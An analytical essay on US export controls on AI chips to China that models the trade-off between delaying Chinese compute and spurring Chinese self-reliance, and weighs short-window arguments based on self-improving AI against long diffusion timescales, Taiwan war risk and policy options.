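Some of the strongest critics of the chip controls accept that the policy has slowed China down. In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Castro (2026), the president of ITIF, concedes that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to accept worse technology, but argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success". Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, also expects controls to delay China without securing a lasting American lead. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes the controls, observes that the debate has moved from whether the controls can contain Chinese AI to "for how long". The value of a delay also depends on when the United States most needs to be ahead.

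### When the paths cross

Suppose denial immediately takes away *L* units of a rival's AI capacity, but also makes the rival work harder, so it adds an extra *g* units every year. After *t* years, denial has changed the rival's capacity by *gt* − *L*, which is zero when *t* = *L*/*g*. Until then the rival is weaker than it would have been without denial, and afterwards it is stronger.

In the invented figures below, denial always removes 60 units. If the rival's response adds 5 units a year, the paths cross after 60/5 = 12 years. If it adds 20 units a year, they cross after 3 years.

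| Years after denial | No denial | Denial, weak response (*g* = 5) | Denial, strong response (*g* = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 140 | 90 | 120 |
| 3 | 160 | 115 | 160 |
| 5 | 200 | 165 | 240 |
| 12 | 340 | 340 | 520 |
| 15 | 400 | 415 | 640 |

Denial works if AI capacity matters most in year 2 and backfires if it matters most in year 15, however strongly the rival responds. If it matters most in year 5, a weak response leaves the rival 35 units below where it would have been without denial, while a strong one leaves it 40 units above.

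Compute tends to grow by multiples rather than by fixed amounts, but the reasoning is the same. If denial halves the rival's capacity but raises its yearly growth factor from 2 to 2.2, the rival's capacity overtakes what it would have been without denial after ln 2/ln 1.1, or about seven years.

The total computing a country has done may matter more than its capacity on any one date, because research results accumulate. In that case the rival needs 2*L*/*g* years to make up its loss, or 24 years with the weak response and six with the strong one. The extra growth may also run out. If the additional 5 units a year lasted only eight years, the rival would recover 40 of its 60 units and never reach the path it would otherwise have followed. Allen suggests that Chinese effort had nearly peaked by 2022, which would make an early end to the extra growth more likely.

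Four years after the October 2022 rules, China almost certainly has less compute than it would have had without them, so the crossing has not happened yet and *L*/*g* must be more than four years. But Chinese companies started looking for substitutes well before they lost the foreign chips they were renting and smuggling. Because part of the response came before much of the loss, the crossing could come sooner than the model implies.

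The model also leaves out what denial costs the country that imposes it. The Internet Governance Project cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that American companies affected by export controls lost 8.9 per cent of their revenue on average. The companies might have spent some of that money on research. The loss should be smaller for AI accelerators as long as other customers will buy every chip that Nvidia can get made.

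### The case for a short decisive period

In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that tighter controls could "lock in a 12-24 month lead in frontier capabilities" by 2028, but that the opportunity might soon pass. The argument depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group judges that AI cannot yet build its successors without human help, but may soon be able to.

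A lead of a few months is worth more when progress is fast. If AI capability doubled every year, a developer six months ahead would have 1.4 times its rival's capability (2^0.5), but if capability doubled every two months, it would have eight times its rival's capability (2^3). Someone who expects progress to speed up that much in the next few years has little reason to care what Chinese factories will make in 2035.

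The follower would still reach the same point six months later. The lead would be decisive only if the leader used it to gain something lasting, such as a larger lead in research. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, but *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that it may do research only 1.9 times as fast, because research speed does not rise in proportion to compute. The speed advantage is roughly the square root of the compute advantage. If the same relation held for whole countries, doubling the ratio of American to Chinese compute would multiply the speed of American research relative to China's by only about 1.4.

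Parrack also warns that the American lead is largely illusory if China can catch up by distilling or stealing American models. Chip controls would then delay China for much less time than Anthropic expects, unless American companies also improved their security.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they had fewer chips. However, Amodei has also called for limits on the speed of American companies, including his own. Rhodium points out that the two proposals fit together, because if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if something slows China as well.

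### The case that decades of use matter more

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding expects the contest to last much longer. In an interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he argues that countries often led past industrial revolutions by spreading new technology throughout their economies rather than by monopolising the key inventions. This took several decades and required large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology to each industry. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to train such engineers, and that many Chinese companies still lack even the cloud computing services through which they would use AI.

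Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, attacked Anthropic's paper soon after it came out. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the assumption that transformative AI will arrive within two years and that only actions taken in that time will count. It notes that Amodei had published a version of the same argument in January 2025. Repeated claims of a two-year window deserve some suspicion, but AI did improve enormously between Amodei's essay and Anthropic's paper.

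If Ding is right about the timescale, denial looks like a mistake under both sets of numbers in the model, because the paths cross within 12 years. But his argument also makes chips less important, because if China's main handicap is a shortage of engineers and cloud services, losing compute would hurt it less and a larger domestic chip industry would help it less. Still, running AI throughout an economy also takes a great deal of compute. Parrack calculates that an American compute advantage of nine to one would let the United States deploy about nine times as many AI workers, even if Chinese models were just as good.

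Ding's history may be a poor guide to AI, because AI might help with its own adoption, which electric motors could not do. An AI agent that can write software and redesign a company's procedures might do some of the work that used to take a generation of engineers. It would still have to get past regulators, old equipment and managers who distrust it, so adoption could easily take longer than Anthropic's two years.

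Both sides of the debate over controls argue that time is short. Castro, who wants fewer controls, writes that the United States has "a limited window to strengthen its lead", and he would use it to sell more American technology abroad.

### Rhodium's scenarios

The same model applies to Rhodium's December 2026 projections, which compare renting American compute to Chinese companies with strict enforcement of the controls. In 2027 China would have about 14 per cent as much compute as the United States under the looser policy and 8 per cent under the stricter one. If strict controls also caused Chinese production to grow fast instead of slowly, China would make up that loss by 2030. If production grew at the same rate under either policy, the loss would more than double by 2030, with no sign of being made up later. Rhodium gives results for both growth rates under each policy, so its figures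 do not show whether strict controls would make Chinese production grow faster.

Rhodium thinks a muddle between the two policies is more likely than either. Washington fears Chinese retaliation, and the president's advisers disagree and keep changing. In the model, a muddle combines a small *L* with a large *g*, because China would keep getting many American chips but have good reason to expect the supply to end. That would be worse for the United States than either policy applied consistently, unless Beijing also came to believe that it could safely wait.

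### Chips and Japan's oil

A country that is losing access to something vital may also attack before its position gets worse. In 2023 the investor Ray Dalio compared the chip controls to the oil embargo that preceded Pearl Harbor, saying that "chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). 19FortyFive writes that the West is "slowly strangling" China's access to advanced chips and warns that China could become desperate, though it accepts that China is richer than Japan was and has a much larger domestic economy.

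Copeland has developed the comparison furthest. His book *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024) applies his theory of trade expectations to American foreign policy since the Revolution and then to China. According to a review by the Independent Institute, Copeland advises Washington not to worsen the prospects of a rival in economic decline, because Japan responded to such treatment with war. He does not think China has peaked yet. A more critical review from Air University Press faults the chapter on China for putting too little responsibility on Beijing.

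*When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland 2022) applies the argument to Taiwan. Copeland writes that China's hopes of catching up with the United States depend on Taiwanese chips, as Japan's position depended on foreign oil. If Chinese officials expected to be cut off from those chips, they might take the island at once. In June 2022, a prominent Chinese economist had called for seizing Taiwan if Washington ever imposed sanctions like those on Russia.

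Two months after Copeland's essay, Washington barred China from buying the best AI chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. China has not invaded in the four years since. Copeland could reply that China's expectations of trade never collapsed, because it could still buy less advanced chips and rent or smuggle better ones. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the controls so far have not been comparable to the embargo of 1941.

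China also faces no deadline like Japan's, because an accelerator can run for years, whereas a warship burns its oil. If a country bought accelerators at a steady rate and each lasted five years, 60 per cent of them would still be working two years after the last delivery. They would fall behind newer American ones, but gradually, without forcing a decision before a particular winter. China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory is more like oil because its factories use it up, but Chinese suppliers have begun to make their own.

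Japan could not find a substitute for most of its imported oil, while China already makes usable accelerators. Beijing has even held back purchases of hundreds of thousands of H200s that Washington was willing to allow. Tojo's government would almost certainly have accepted American oil in the autumn of 1941. Chinese leaders evidently believe they can wait for domestic chips, which strongly suggests that they do not see the shortage as Japan saw its own.

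Seizing Taiwan would probably not solve the problem. Copeland himself warns that an invasion could destroy the chip factories by accident. Even undamaged factories would need spare parts, chemicals, software and engineers from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments would almost certainly cut them off. An army cannot keep EUV machines running for long without ASML, whereas its own engineers can repair an oil well.

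However, China might benefit even if the factories were destroyed. TSMC makes most of the accelerators on which the American lead depends, and the controls already keep the best of them from China, so destroying the factories would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. Before 2022, a war would have deprived China of some of its own best chips, so the controls have removed one small reason for restraint. *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (Pottinger, 2023) considers the opposite approach, withholding equipment so that China stays dependent on imported chips and has more to lose by fighting. In a war, China would still lose its trade with the West and its supply of less advanced Taiwanese chips, and these losses probably matter more to Beijing than any effect on AI.

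China has nuclear weapons, and so does the United States, which it would risk fighting in a war over Taiwan. Falling behind in AI would not by itself expose China to conquest, so China faces a window of opportunity there more than a window of vulnerability. This could change if Chinese leaders came to believe that advanced AI would let the United States disable their nuclear forces.

Chinese leaders might believe they face a deadline because of the American argument that the decisive period will be short. If self-improving AI will give the leader a lasting advantage within two or three years, China does have a deadline, however many chips it has stockpiled. The stronger this case for denial is, the more reason Beijing would have to act before American AI reached that stage. It could try to steal the models, sabotage data centres or blockade Taiwan, all less drastic than an invasion. So far,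 the public evidence does not show that Chinese leaders expect such a sudden change.

Denying China chips could make American leaders either more or less reckless. Nuclear weapons make a preventive attack on Chinese chip factories very unlikely, but a government that fears losing its lead may still press its companies to rush. Parrack argues that rushing has already set OpenAI back by weeks or months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A larger compute lead would give the United States more room to be careful, but it would have to choose to use the lead that way.

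### What Americans cite as grounds for tighter controls

If the argument for self-created windows is right, export controls will provoke Chinese progress, which Washington will then cite as a reason for more controls. In the clearest case, the Commerce Department widened its controls on Huawei in May 2020 after the first ones had prompted the company to find substitutes.

Recent official statements fit the loop less well. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls for "denying our foreign adversaries access to this resource" because compute enables "novel military capabilities". That would be a reason to withhold chips even if China were making no progress. According to Tao, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told CNN on 29 November 2026 that Washington would tighten its controls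 if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He was responding to leaks in the controls rather than to better Chinese chips.

Leaks of restricted chips are a concern. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. It also says that Jensen Huang is back in charge of Nvidia after his brief departure, but that Congress is unlikely to return to its earlier policy.

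Anthropic, though a company and not a government, comes closer to citing a rival buildup that the controls provoked as a reason to act. It says that Chinese AI efforts "trail closely" behind American ones and gives this as a reason to act now. But it blames distillation and evasion of the controls, neither of which is a domestic buildup provoked by the controls.

Other supporters defend the controls by pointing to weak Chinese hardware. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, says that China's best chips are "falling further behind", partly because of the controls, and that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei could reach 17 times by 2027. Both claims can be true, because Chinese models can be close behind while Chinese chips are far behind. But if supporters can cite both Chinese success and Chinese failure in defense of the policy, it needs a clear test of when it has stopped working.

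Companies may also be part of the loop. The Internet Governance Project cites a Reuters report that the American memory maker Micron has been a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Micron competes with Chinese memory makers, so it gains more from such a law as they improve. If controls helped those firms grow, their growth could lead to further controls, even if no official gave it as the reason.

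### Three policies and how each could fail

One option is to sell China chips but withhold the equipment for making them. Copeland recommended in 2022 that Washington reassure Beijing about its supply of Taiwanese chips while still denying it Dutch chipmaking machines. This would take some customers from Huawei and leave Chinese factories without the best tools, so both *L* and *g* should be small. This policy suits someone who agrees with Ding that the contest will last for decades, or who worries about a repeat of 1941.

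The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, objects that H200 sales would give China better chips than it can make, in much larger numbers. Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before late 2027, so the sales would help China most in the years that Anthropic considers decisive. In another analysis, the institute suggests that Beijing may be refusing weaker American chips to obtain stronger ones.

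The policy of selling American AI chips to China depends on Chinese companies buying them, and Beijing has already stopped most of those companies from doing so. Renting the chips through American cloud firms would avoid shipping anything and let Washington cut off access quickly, but Beijing may dislike renting because access could be cut off. Even large sales would not make the policy a success if Huawei and the Chinese toolmakers kept growing as fast as before, because the United States would have strengthened Chinese AI without slowing Chinese self-reliance.

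One option is to **withhold both** chips and manufacturing equipment. In September 2026 Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Feith and Chris McGuire also want tight controls. Washington would be accepting a larger *g* to get a large *L*, so this policy makes most sense if the decisive period is near or if China cannot replace the equipment for a long time.

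Supporters of the export controls should start to doubt them if Washington largely stops chip smuggling and rental but the compute available to Chinese companies still grows faster than America's for several years. The figure to watch would be China's output of accelerators that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, because it would rise if China were responding successfully to the controls. If Chinese models stayed within a few months of American ones after Chinese companies lost access to both foreign chips and distillation, compute would matter less than supporters think. And if self-improving AI had not given anyone a lasting advantage by 2030, the best reason for risking a stronger China later would be gone.

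One option is to negotiate limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomes the White House's steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Beijing has dismissed his earlier plan as a Cold War script. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to throttle trade to obtain limits that bind both countries.

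An agreement would face the commitment problem, since each side would gain by secretly training a better model. Amodei accepts that verification would be hard. Ding cites a modest precedent from the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists shared some information on nuclear safety despite their governments' hostility. He suggests building similar contacts between AI scientists now, so that they trust each other before an urgent problem arises.

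Large undeclared data centres, or a model too capable for its developer's reported compute, would suggest that a deal was failing. The threat of throttling could do harm even before a deal. If talks dragged on while Washington kept threatening to cut off trade, China would have the same reason to replace American technology as under an embargo, but could still buy it in the meantime.
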